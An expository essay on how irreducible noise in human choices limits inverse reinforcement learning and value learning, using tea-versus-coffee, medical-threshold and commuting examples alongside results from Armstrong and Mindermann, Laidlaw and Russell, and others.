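# Irreducible noise in human choices as a limit on learning values from behaviour

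## Noisy choices and the two things they may limit

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from evidence about them, so that a machine can act on it. When the evidence is behaviour, the standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain what someone did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that gets the most reward. This suits chess, where the rules determine who won, much better than household work, because nobody knows how to write down a reward for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work on robots. Their survey also describes what they believe is the largest published use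 of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of travellers' route preferences that a team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

People often give different answers to the same question on different days, and a commuter may take two different roads on mornings that look identical in the data. Any record of human choices therefore contains some variation that no model can predict from the recorded information. This variation might limit how much anyone can learn about values from behaviour. Whether it does depends on whether the goal is to predict a person's next choice or to recover the preference behind the choices. The same variation can make the next choice almost impossible to predict while making the preference only slightly harder to recover.

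### Predicting the next cup

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee on 75% of mornings, and one morning's choice doesn't affect the next. The record lists only the drink chosen, without dates or notes on the weather or the night before.

A forecaster does best by predicting tea every day, which is right 75% of the time, because nothing in the record distinguishes a coffee morning from a tea morning. Predicting coffee on a random quarter of mornings, to match how often the person drinks it, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

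Entropy gives a finer measure of the same limit. It is the average uncertainty of an outcome, in bits, and Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. Each of the tea drinker's choices has 0.81 bits, which is closer to the coin flip than most people would guess from "75% tea".

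Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, given the recorded features. Its size depends on the scoring rule. If we count wrong guesses, it is 25%. Suppose instead that the forecaster announces a probability of tea and is penalised by the squared distance between that probability and the outcome (1 for tea, 0 for coffee). The lowest average penalty is then 0.1875, which the forecaster gets by announcing 75% every morning. Announcing 60% raises the average to 0.21. The extra 0.0225 is the square of the gap between 60% and 75%. It comes from learnable structure, so a better model would remove it. The other 0.1875 would remain however many mornings the forecaster studied.

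### Recovering the preference

To get from the frequency to the preference takes an assumption about where the inconsistency comes from. Economists usually supply it with a random utility model, in which a person picks the option whose value plus a random term is highest. Write u(A) and u(B) for the values of two options. The person takes A whenever u(A) plus its random term exceeds u(B) plus its own. If the random terms are independent draws from one particular hump-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, the arithmetic comes out neatly:

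P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the logit form of the model, which machine-learning researchers know as the softmax. Two options of equal value each get half the choices, and as the gap in value widens, the probability of the better one climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Turned round, the formula gives the gap in value from the frequency:

u(A) − u(B) = ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) )

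For the tea drinker that is ln(0.75/0.25), or ln 3, about 1.1. Under the model, this is the exact difference in value between tea and coffee for this person. The probabilities determine only this difference, not the value of each drink, so the person may love both or merely put up with both. Rawat and Rust give the general version for choices that unfold over time, which has the same restriction. The difference is measured in units of the scale of the random term, so 1.1 means that tea's lead is slightly larger than the scale of the noise.

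So more data cannot raise the forecaster's accuracy above 75%, but it does let the analyst estimate the preference more precisely. The standard error of the 1.1 estimate is about 0.23 with 100 mornings on record and about 0.02 with 10,000.

A model can also predict choices as accurately as possible and still be badly wrong about the preference. If one model puts the chance of tea at 51% and another puts it at 99%, both predict tea every morning and are right 75% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model of this record can reach. Yet the first implies that the person barely prefers tea (a difference in value of 0.04), and the second implies a very strong preference (4.6). Scoring the models on their probabilities, rather than on how many choices they predict correctly, would reveal these errors.

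The figure of 1.1 depends on the noise model, the assumption about how error or chance turns preferences into choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for optimal behaviour, which contains no error. If the choices in the tea record were optimal, with fixed values and nothing unrecorded, the person would take coffee on some mornings and tea on others only if the two were worth exactly the same to them, so the difference in value would be zero. Both readings fit the observed frequency of 75%, and there is a proof that choices alone cannot separate preference from error without some assumption about the error.

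One response is to measure the preference in a second way, for instance by asking how much the person would pay to have tea instead of coffee. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choices and stated valuations as two noisy measures of a single underlying preference, where a stated valuation equals the true one plus a random error. The second measure helps, but it needs its own noise model. A disagreement between the two measures shows that people want different things when they choose and when they name a price only if the noise is the same in both tasks, which the paper considers a very strong assumption to make without evidence. If preferences are instead assumed to be stable, the paper's data imply that choices are noisier than valuations.

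How much this matters depends on what the machine is meant to do. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, distinguishes imitation, which at best matches human performance, from learning what people care about well enough to do better for them than they would do for themselves. A perfect imitator of the tea drinker would serve coffee at random on a quarter of mornings, and would match the person's own pick only 62.5% of the time. A machine that maximised the inferred value would serve tea every day. That is better than the person manages alone if the coffee mornings are slips, but worse if they are the mornings when the person badly needs coffee. Shah argues in the discussion under the post that doing better than people would themselves requires a good model of the mistakes they make.

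### Irreducible relative to what was recorded

Suppose now that someone starts recording how the tea drinker slept, and a quarter of the nights turn out to be bad. The person has coffee 70% of the time after a bad night and 10% of the time after a good one, so they still have coffee on one morning in four overall. A forecaster who knows how the person slept can predict coffee after bad nights and tea after good ones, and will be right 85% of the time. The remaining entropy falls from 0.81 bits to 0.57. The person is no more consistent than before, but some of the apparent noise is now explained by sleep. The old ceiling of 75% therefore depended partly on the person and partly on how little had been recorded.

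The estimated preference also changes with sleep. After a good night, tea leads by ln 9, about 2.2. After a bad night, coffee leads by about 0.85. The earlier estimate of 1.1 matches neither value, nor the average across all mornings, which is about 1.4. It was exact under a model in which the random term has the same distribution every morning, but that distribution depends on sleep. An unrecorded cause can therefore distort the recovered preference as well as limit prediction, so the encouraging result above calls for some caution.

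Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, make the general point that claims about what is predictable hold only relative to a set of information. They split the gap between a prediction and the truth into four parts. In terms of the tea drinker:

- The model may have the wrong shape, for example by assuming that each lost hour of sleep matters equally when only very short nights do.
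- The outcome may be mismeasured, as when someone logs a herbal infusion as tea.
- The features may be missing or poor, like a sleep tracker that counts lying awake as sleep.
- Whatever is left is inherent randomness.

Yan and Rahal reserve the word "irreducible" for inherent randomness. They argue that nobody can know how large this randomness is, because nobody can foresee what data will become collectible or how good the algorithms will get. Statistics textbooks use the word more loosely, as this section does, for the error that remains given the current features. This error need not be inherently random, and researchers can estimate it for a given dataset, for instance from retest agreement, the share of answers people repeat when asked the same question again. Yan and Rahal's warning applies when a reader takes such an estimate for a permanent fact about human beings.

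They add that the limit also depends on how one poses the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when. The tea drinker example shows the same effect without new data. Nobody can predict the drink on a given morning with more than 75% accuracy from the drinks alone, but the number of teas in the next 30 mornings will fall between 18 and 27 with a probability of about 97%.

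### What the remainder may contain

A person might choose coffee on a quarter of mornings for several different reasons. Chance in the brain may make a fairly close comparison come out differently on different days. The person may slip, for example by reaching for the wrong tin while half awake. Circumstances that nobody recorded, like the bad nights, may account for some of the coffee. Tastes may also change. Nine months of tea followed by three months of coffee is also 75% tea, but a forecaster who had the dates and always predicted the previous day's drink would be wrong on about one morning in the year. Or the person may like variety and have coffee because the last three drinks were tea, in which case the order of the mornings holds information that the frequency alone leaves out.

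The logit formula is no help in telling these apart, because more than one account of the person leads to it. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always takes the best option and only looks random, because the observer sees just part of what the person sees. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often starts instead from someone who values randomness for its own sake, and who maximises expected value plus a bonus for the entropy of their own choices. With two drinks, and p for the probability of tea, this person picks p to maximise

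p·u(tea) + (1 − p)·u(coffee) + H(p)

with H now in natural logarithms. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = u(tea) − u(coffee), the logit formula again. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, but they point to a third account, from Matějka and McKay in 2015, in which entropy stands for the cost of finding out which option is better.

The machine that serves the tea should act differently depending on which account is right. If the person is responding to things the observer cannot see, serving tea every day overrides their good reasons for sometimes choosing coffee. If the person enjoys variety, it takes that away. If finding out which drink would be better today is too much trouble at seven in the morning, some of the coffees are mistakes that a better-informed machine could prevent.

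A record may also pool people who differ. Suppose 100 colleagues share a kitchen, where 75 always drink tea and 25 always drink coffee. The record lists each drink but not who drank it. The frequency of tea is 75%, the entropy is 0.81 bits a cup, and the logit formula gives a difference in value of 1.1, just as it did for the single drinker. But none of the 100 has that preference. Each person's choice is entirely predictable, so adding names to the record would bring the entropy to zero.

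## How much a noisy record can reveal when the noise is understood

The tea drinker's record gave a definite difference in value only because the logit formula linked frequencies to preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* shows that an analyst who assumes only that errors average out to zero can't rule out any pattern of choices and stated valuations. If the analyst has the right noise model, noise slows learning but doesn't limit what the analyst can eventually learn, and in one respect it helps.

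### What one answer is worth

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. For a preference and a choice it is

I(preference; choice) = H(choice) − H(choice given preference)

The first term is the uncertainty about the choice when the preference is unknown. The second is the irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew the preference perfectly. For the tea drinker, the second term is the 0.81 bits calculated earlier. If the analyst starts with no idea which drink the person prefers, the first term is 1 bit, so the first choice supplies 0.19 bits about the preference, and later choices add to that.

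Suppose a household assistant has to learn five either/or preferences of a new user, such as tea or coffee, or window open or shut at night. If all 32 possible profiles are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 5 bits, so five perfectly reliable yes/no answers are enough. If each answer is right only 75% of the time, it carries at most 0.19 bits, and the assistant needs at least 5/0.19, or about 27 answers. If each is right 55% of the time, it carries at most 0.0072 bits, and the minimum is about 690.

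These figures are for near-certainty, since noisy answers always leave some doubt. If a 5% chance of picking the wrong profile is acceptable, the assistant needs at least 24 answers at 75% reliability. All these figures are minimums, and simple methods need many more answers. Asking each of the five questions 19 times and taking the majority answer gets the whole profile right about 96% of the time, but that takes 95 answers. Shannon proved in 1948 that clever coding can get arbitrarily close to the limit when the message is long. For preferences, though, this would mean asking questions like "Is exactly one of these true: you prefer tea, you sleep with the window open?", and few people would answer those as reliably as a plain question about tea.

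More answers lead the assistant to the right profile only if every pair of profiles produces different answer frequencies on at least one question. If so, the assistant can eventually understand the 55% user as well as the perfectly reliable one, but it needs about 140 times as many answers.

Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning leaves out the extra observations that noise requires. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work on how many demonstrations the technique needs assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator. A learner can identify the best action in a situation after seeing such a person act in it once, but needs to see a noisy demonstrator act in it many times.

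### Order and strength

Knowing which of two options a person prefers is different from knowing by how much, and noise affects the two very differently.

The analyst can order two options by which one the person chose more often. If the person takes the better option 75% of the time, the majority is right with 95% probability after 9 choices. At 55% this takes about 270 choices, and at 51% nearly 7,000. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%.

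Under the logit model, a 55% split between two options means they differ in value by only 0.2, so a machine that ranks them the wrong way round may do the person little harm. This holds only if the noise is about equally large for every pair. Someone deciding between two surgical treatments may waver because the question is hard to think about, even though one treatment would be far better for them.

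Measuring strength of preference takes a little calculus. Write Δ for the difference in value between tea and coffee, and p for the chance of tea, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). Let y be 1 if the person takes tea and 0 if they take coffee. The log-likelihood of one choice is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

As Δ changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), and the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ simplifies to y − p. Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation pins down an unknown quantity, is the average square of this slope. Since y has mean p, that is just the variance of a yes/no outcome:

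Fisher information = p(1 − p)

After n independent choices, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), so more consistent people are harder to measure. A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 choices when the person is evenly split, about 530 when they choose tea 75% of the time, and about 10,000 when they choose it 99% of the time.

This is because the estimate depends on the exceptions. Someone who takes tea 99% of the time has coffee about once in 100 mornings, but there is a 37% chance that a record of 100 mornings contains no coffee. The formula would then give an infinitely strong preference for tea.

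One might object that 0.1 is an unfairly strict standard for a large difference. The last column of the table below therefore asks for a standard error of 10% of the difference itself. (At 99% this is a rough guide, because the estimate would depend on about five exceptions.)

| Chance of taking the better option | Difference in value | Choices to get the order right (95%) | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 | Choices for a standard error of 10% of the difference |
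|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 270 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 9 | 530 | 440 |
| 92% | 2.44 | 3 | 1,400 | 230 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 10,000 | 480 |

By this proportional standard, the difference in value is easiest to estimate when a person takes the better option about 92% of the time. More noise makes the difference harder to detect, and less noise leaves too few choices of the worse option to measure its size well.

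### Why some noise helps

Someone who prefers tea to coffee and chooses without noise will take tea every morning, whether the preference is slight or strong, so their choices show only which drink they prefer. A noisy person takes coffee more often when the two are close, so how often they choose each drink also gives information about the strength of the preference. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) develops this into a formal theory in which random choices reveal utilities, and the difference between two utilities measures both how strongly someone prefers one option and how easy they find the comparison. Strength is still measured relative to the noise. If the same noise affects the choice of drink and the choice about the window, the analyst can learn, for example, that one preference is twice as strong as the other.

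Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the mutual information between a person's reward function and the person's policy, meaning the full set of probabilities with which the person acts. They proved that in some cases with a single situation and two actions, a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about the reward, while a noisy person's policy identifies it completely, however many candidate rewards there are. The noisy person is Boltzmann-rational, which for a single choice means following the logit formula. Something similar would happen with the tea drinker if the analyst already knew that tea was better and wanted to know which of 32 possible amounts it was better by. A rational drinker would always choose tea, whatever the amount, while a noisy drinker would choose it with a different frequency for each amount.

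The theorem compares policies, which nobody observes directly. Telling 32 similar frequencies apart could take a great many mornings of observation. Chan and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with limited data. They built 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible rewards. A learner that knew the right model of the simulated person watched up to 30 steps at a time. With 30 steps, the learner found out more about the reward from moderately noisy behaviour than from perfect behaviour, but too much noise made inference worse.

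Some biases helped as well. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing, because they merged in much the same way whatever they cared about. All these results come from simulations, and the advantage depends on having the right model of the person. When the learner modelled biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

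Strength of preference can also be measured by asking people for a number instead of a choice. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that as answers accumulate, the error falls at the same rate for both methods, up to a constant factor, even though a choice carries at most one bit. Which kind of question is better therefore depends on how noisy each answer is. Their guarantee for choices requires a limit on how far apart the options can be in value. Without one, the worst-case error is unbounded, for the same reason that the 99% tea drinker was hard to measure.

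### When the person is the one who is uncertain

People's uncertainty about the right choice can also reveal how strong their preferences are. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who have this uncertainty but choose without any noise.

Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency-room doctor who has only test results and medical records to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They assign a loss of c to treating a healthy patient and a loss of 1 − c to failing to treat a heart attack. They prove that this one number is enough, because any set of losses for the four combinations of decision and actual condition leads to the same decisions as some value of c, as long as a correct decision is always better than a mistake.

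Let q be the probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor sees. The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c, and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

So the doctor treats every patient whose risk is at least c. An analyst who knows each patient's risk can infer the doctor's values from the risk at which the decisions switch. A doctor who starts treating at a risk of 20% has c = 0.2 and regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

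Only patients near the threshold help to locate it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the analyst will find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly how densely the patients' risks cluster around the threshold. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If nine patients in ten are obvious cases and only the tenth has a risk drawn from that even spread, the figure rises to 738. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions will do, because every sensible doctor would treat the same patients. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

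Making the estimate of c five times as precise takes five times as many of the doctor's decisions, but 25 times as many of the noisy tea drinker's choices. The doctor is perfectly consistent, so one patient close to the threshold on each side is enough to locate it. If the record listed only "treated" and "not treated", without the charts, the doctor would look as random as the tea drinker.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider an imperfect doctor, who may ignore some of the evidence, for instance by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of the rest. If the analyst knows what the doctor ignores, the same formula applies, with an adjusted risk in place of q. If the analyst has to work that out too, c is still recoverable under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², as it does for noisy choices. Laidlaw and Russell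 show that if the analyst assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal overall, even unlimited data would leave c undetermined.

The weakest assumption is probably that the analyst knows the risks and the doctor judges them correctly. A doctor who overestimates every risk would treat more patients, and the analyst would conclude that this doctor is unusually afraid of missing a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know the true risks and would have to estimate them, and that people may not weigh probabilities as the model requires. The result is still useful for choosing what to observe, because a machine will learn more about someone's values from their decisions in difficult cases than in easy ones.

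### How many dimensions values have

The examples so far had one or a few unknown numbers. Human values may have many more, which could make the amount of data the real obstacle. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this argument and holds that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed motivation through a small number of narrow channels. On this view, lossy compression would produce inconsistency, so inconsistency may be a hopeful sign. The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers.

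The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a learner that watches an expert and tries to do about as well, when the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. They proved that it suffices to watch

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert, and δ is the chance of failure. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, 1,000 features require about 21 billion demonstrations and 10 features about 120 million. The post gives "at least 20 billion" for complex values and a saving of "about 200" times for simple ones. The exact ratio is 177, so the arithmetic is fine.

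The post's interpretation is much weaker, because it treats the formula as the number of demonstrations *necessary*, while Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many are enough. A learner might need far fewer. In their experiments on a simulated grid with 64 features and the same discount factor, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. With the post's settings, the formula would give about a billion.

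The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount. Each step can earn a reward of up to 1, so with γ at 0.99 the total can reach 100, and a shortfall of 0.1 is only 0.1% of that. A 10% tolerance would mean setting ε to 10, which lowers the requirement for 1,000 features from 21 billion to 2.1 million.

The number of demonstrations needed also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of features, k. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for the same problem in which k appears only inside the logarithm. With the 10% tolerance, and ignoring other approximation errors, about 19,000 demonstrations suffice for 1,000 features and about 11,000 for 10. Having simple values, with 10 features instead of 1,000, therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of less than 2, instead of 177. Syed and Schapire believed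 that the same improvement applied to Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm.

These bounds all concern matching the expert's performance, which is easier than learning what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. The number of dimensions does matter when the goal is to recover values from noisy choices. Shah and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the values of a set of items, to a given average precision, grows in proportion to the number of items, and that no method can avoid this. The same holds when the unknowns are weights on features. The Fisher information gives a rough idea of the scale. If 400 nearly even choices measure one difference to within 0.1, then 10 unknown weights take about 4,000 choices and 1,000 weights about 400,000, which is still far below 20 billion. At ten seconds a choice, 400,000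 choices would take 28 working weeks, far too much to ask of one person.

A learner needs fewer comparisons if most features don't matter to the person. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that when only k of d weights are nonzero, the number of comparisons needed grows with k·log(d/k) instead of d. For 10 relevant features among 1,000, this is about 46 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which ten matter. The method that achieves the best rate is too slow for large problems because it has to try every possible subset of features, but a standard shortcut comes close under some conditions on the data. Yao and colleagues found that methods of this kind also predicted better on data used to train language models.

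The post is right that simpler values are easier to learn, but the evidence doesn't support its stronger claim that complex ones are hopeless. A commenter raises a more basic problem with counting dimensions. The post cites research suggesting that a few directions inside a language model capture most of what people prefer. The commenter replies that the model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single number. A direction is useful only to a mind that already has the concept. The formulas above also apply only to a learner who knows the features and lacks just their weights. They leave out the work of learning what the features are, which may be the larger part.

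The post proposes a test of whether values have about 10 dimensions. If they do, a model's predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. But predictions also level off as they approach the prediction ceiling, and when this happens depends on the noise as well as the number of dimensions. Interpreting a plateau therefore requires first knowing how consistent the person is.

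### Where more data stops helping

The encouraging results above rely on many independent choices that all reflect one stable preference, but some of the choices people care about most don't meet these conditions.

A person may decide only once whether to have children or whether to emigrate. If such a decision follows the underlying preference 75% of the time, an observer with no other information can be at most 75% sure of the preference. The observer can also use other people's decisions, or smaller decisions by the same person, but only by assuming that they reflect similar preferences. Response times also provide evidence, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that under the kind of noise the logit model assumes, an analyst can use response times to calculate choice probabilities even for options that the person has never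 chosen between.

Asking a hypothetical question many times is a poor substitute, because the answers aren't independent. People remember what they said, and a bad mood affects every answer given that afternoon. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of 0.1, then an unlimited number of answers gives no more information than 10 independent ones. This limit applies even if the analyst knows the correlation exactly.

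Preferences can also change faster than the data come in. Suppose that tea's lead over coffee drifts at random by about 0.05 a day, which typically adds up to a change of about 1 over a year, and that the person makes one choice a day. Older choices gradually become less informative about the current preference. By the standard formula for tracking a moving quantity, the standard error for that preference settles at about 0.34, whether the record covers two years or twenty. Halving that error would take 16 choices a day.

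Finally, someone with no preference may still answer a question, perhaps by always ticking the top box. If the options always appear in the same order, their answers will be perfectly consistent, and the logit formula will imply a very strong preference for whichever option comes first.

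## Why choices alone do not separate preference from error

An analyst with the right noise model can recover a preference from noisy choices by collecting enough of them. In practice, the analyst has to guess the noise model, and the choices provide little evidence about which model is right.

### Every preference fits some kind of error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the rewards into behaviour, so it contains the person's skill, habits, biases and slips. Write π for the person's policy, meaning what they do in every possible situation. A pair fits the person if

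p(R) = π

Suppose the analyst knows the policy π exactly, which is more than any real dataset could provide. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof simply chooses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The tea drinker's record therefore fits someone who loves tea, someone who hates it, and someone who cares only about the number of spoons in the drawer.

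A machine that acts on the wrong reward could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a machine falls short of the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the analyst can't rule that one out.

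Problems like this usually have an easy answer. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists cope by preferring simple curves. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits:

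- A perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. The tea drinker wanted tea on every tea morning and coffee on every coffee morning, and has never made a mistake.
- A reversed planner, which always picks the worst option, with the negative of that reward. The tea drinker has had the wrong drink every day of their life.
- A planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. The tea drinker wants nothing and moves through the kitchen by reflex.

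The absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can be. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and that step needs hardly any extra code, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair is that program plus a few lines.

Reversing both the planner and the reward that best describe a person leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the logit formula, a person who prefers tea by 1.1 and tends to take the better drink has tea with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or 75%. A person who prefers coffee by 1.1 and tends to take the *worse* drink also has tea 75% of the time. The reversal barely lengthens the program that describes the person, since it adds only two minus signs, so favouring simpler programs cannot distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

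Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a learner that favoured short programs would choose an absurd pair over the true one. An accurate planner has to include the size of every bias, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for getting from behaviour to values. These arguments are reasonable, but none is close to a proof, and the tie between a pair and its reversed twin doesn't depend on them.

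The measure of simplicity is open to some objection, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently strange language the true pair could have the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which operations like inserting a minus sign are short. That seems fair, since designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing the true pair. They also consider counting a program's running time along with its length, but this doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't remove it either. That requirement excludes the three absurd pairs, but an analyst could still apply one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

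### What would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a person who follows a fixed policy that the analyst can already predict perfectly, so it does not depend on irreducible error. Raising the prediction ceiling to 100% would not solve the problem, because someone whose every choice was predictable would be as easy to misread as the tea drinker.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that preferences can be known. People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality, which they call normative assumptions, that were not learned from observing behaviour. They hope that a few modest ones, combined with data, would be enough. For example, the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer rules out both the reversed planner and the planner that ignores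 the reward. To exclude the flawless tea drinker, the analyst might also assume that a person's tastes don't change every morning without a reason.

Evidence of a person's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But even if a quantity in her reasoning were labelled "chance of winning", the reader would still have to know that it really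 played that role, and brains don't have such labels.

In ordinary life we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, or ask her. Both methods are sensible, but they rely on normative assumptions. A policy covers what a person says as well as what they do, so "I reached for the wrong tin" is one more action that a planner must account for. Taking the remark as sincere is a small assumption, but the behaviour alone doesn't justify it.

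So the theorem counts against learning values with no assumptions, which few people attempt. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems. In practice, the danger is a wrong assumption that looks harmless. They give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the product, and infers that they like it. Another pair of planner and reward fits the sales equally well, in which people want what they always wanted and the advertisements have interfered with the planner.

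### Why bias is harder than noise

Armstrong has argued that assuming people are rational apart from some random error does not avoid these difficulties, because bias is a much worse problem than noise. Noise averages out because it has no pattern, but a bias has a pattern that the analyst has to attribute to either the planner or the reward.

Suppose someone thinks a kettle is worth $20, and names a price that differs from this by a random error of about $4. If they have just seen a two-digit number, however, the price moves a fifth of the way towards it:

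price = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × number + random error

People offer $18 on average after seeing the number 10, and $34 after seeing 90. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In the experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the irrelevant number was the last digits of the participant's own social security number.

With a few dozen answers, an analyst can reject the theory that the kettle has one fixed value and the rest is noise, because the prices rise with the number. Two theories remain. One is that the kettle is always worth $20 to this person and the number distorts their answer. The other is that seeing a large number makes the kettle worth more to them, and their answer is accurate apart from the noise. Both theories use the formula above, so they make identical predictions and are equally complex, and further data will never favour either.

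A machine would act very differently on the two theories. On the first, it should never pay more than $20 for a kettle on this person's behalf. On the second, it could make them happier with their kettle by showing them the number 99.

Many real preferences depend on circumstances, so we can't separate preference from error by insisting on simple rewards and letting the planner be as complicated as necessary. Almost everyone will find it silly to say that a person's desire for a kettle depends on a random two-digit number. But the same formula describes a reasonable preference if the number is replaced with the outdoor temperature and the kettle with a cold drink. We regard temperature as a reason to want a drink and a random number as no reason to want a kettle, but that judgment about what people have reason to want isn't in the choice data.

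### When the majority choice is the worse one

Random error causes separate problems, even when it averages out to zero. The assumption that people usually choose what they prefer can fail, although it seems to be one of the weakest normative assumptions possible.

Take a commuter who either cycles (X) or takes the bus (Y), and whose record doesn't include the weather. On average, cycling is worth 1 less than the bus. The weather adds 3 to the difference on the 70% of mornings that are dry and subtracts 7 on the 30% that are wet, so its average effect is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. The commuter takes whichever option is better that morning:

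| | Share of mornings | Average difference (X − Y) | Effect of weather | Difference that morning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | −1 | +3 | +2 | Cycle |
| Wet | 30% | −1 | −7 | −8 | Bus |

The commuter cycles 70% of the time, although the bus is better on average. An analyst who applied the logit formula would conclude that cycling has a higher utility than the bus, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Observing more mornings would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

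How much the analyst's mistake matters depends on what the noise is. If it is weather, the commuter's own choices are excellent, and on average are better than always taking the bus by 1.4 a morning. The analyst's mistake would then do harm only if a machine had to commit to one option, such as buying a bicycle or an annual bus pass. But suppose the differences of +2 and −8 are misperceptions and the true difference is −1 every day. Then the commuter chooses wrongly on 70% of mornings, and a machine with this information would always put them on the bus, even though the record of choices is the same as in the weather case.

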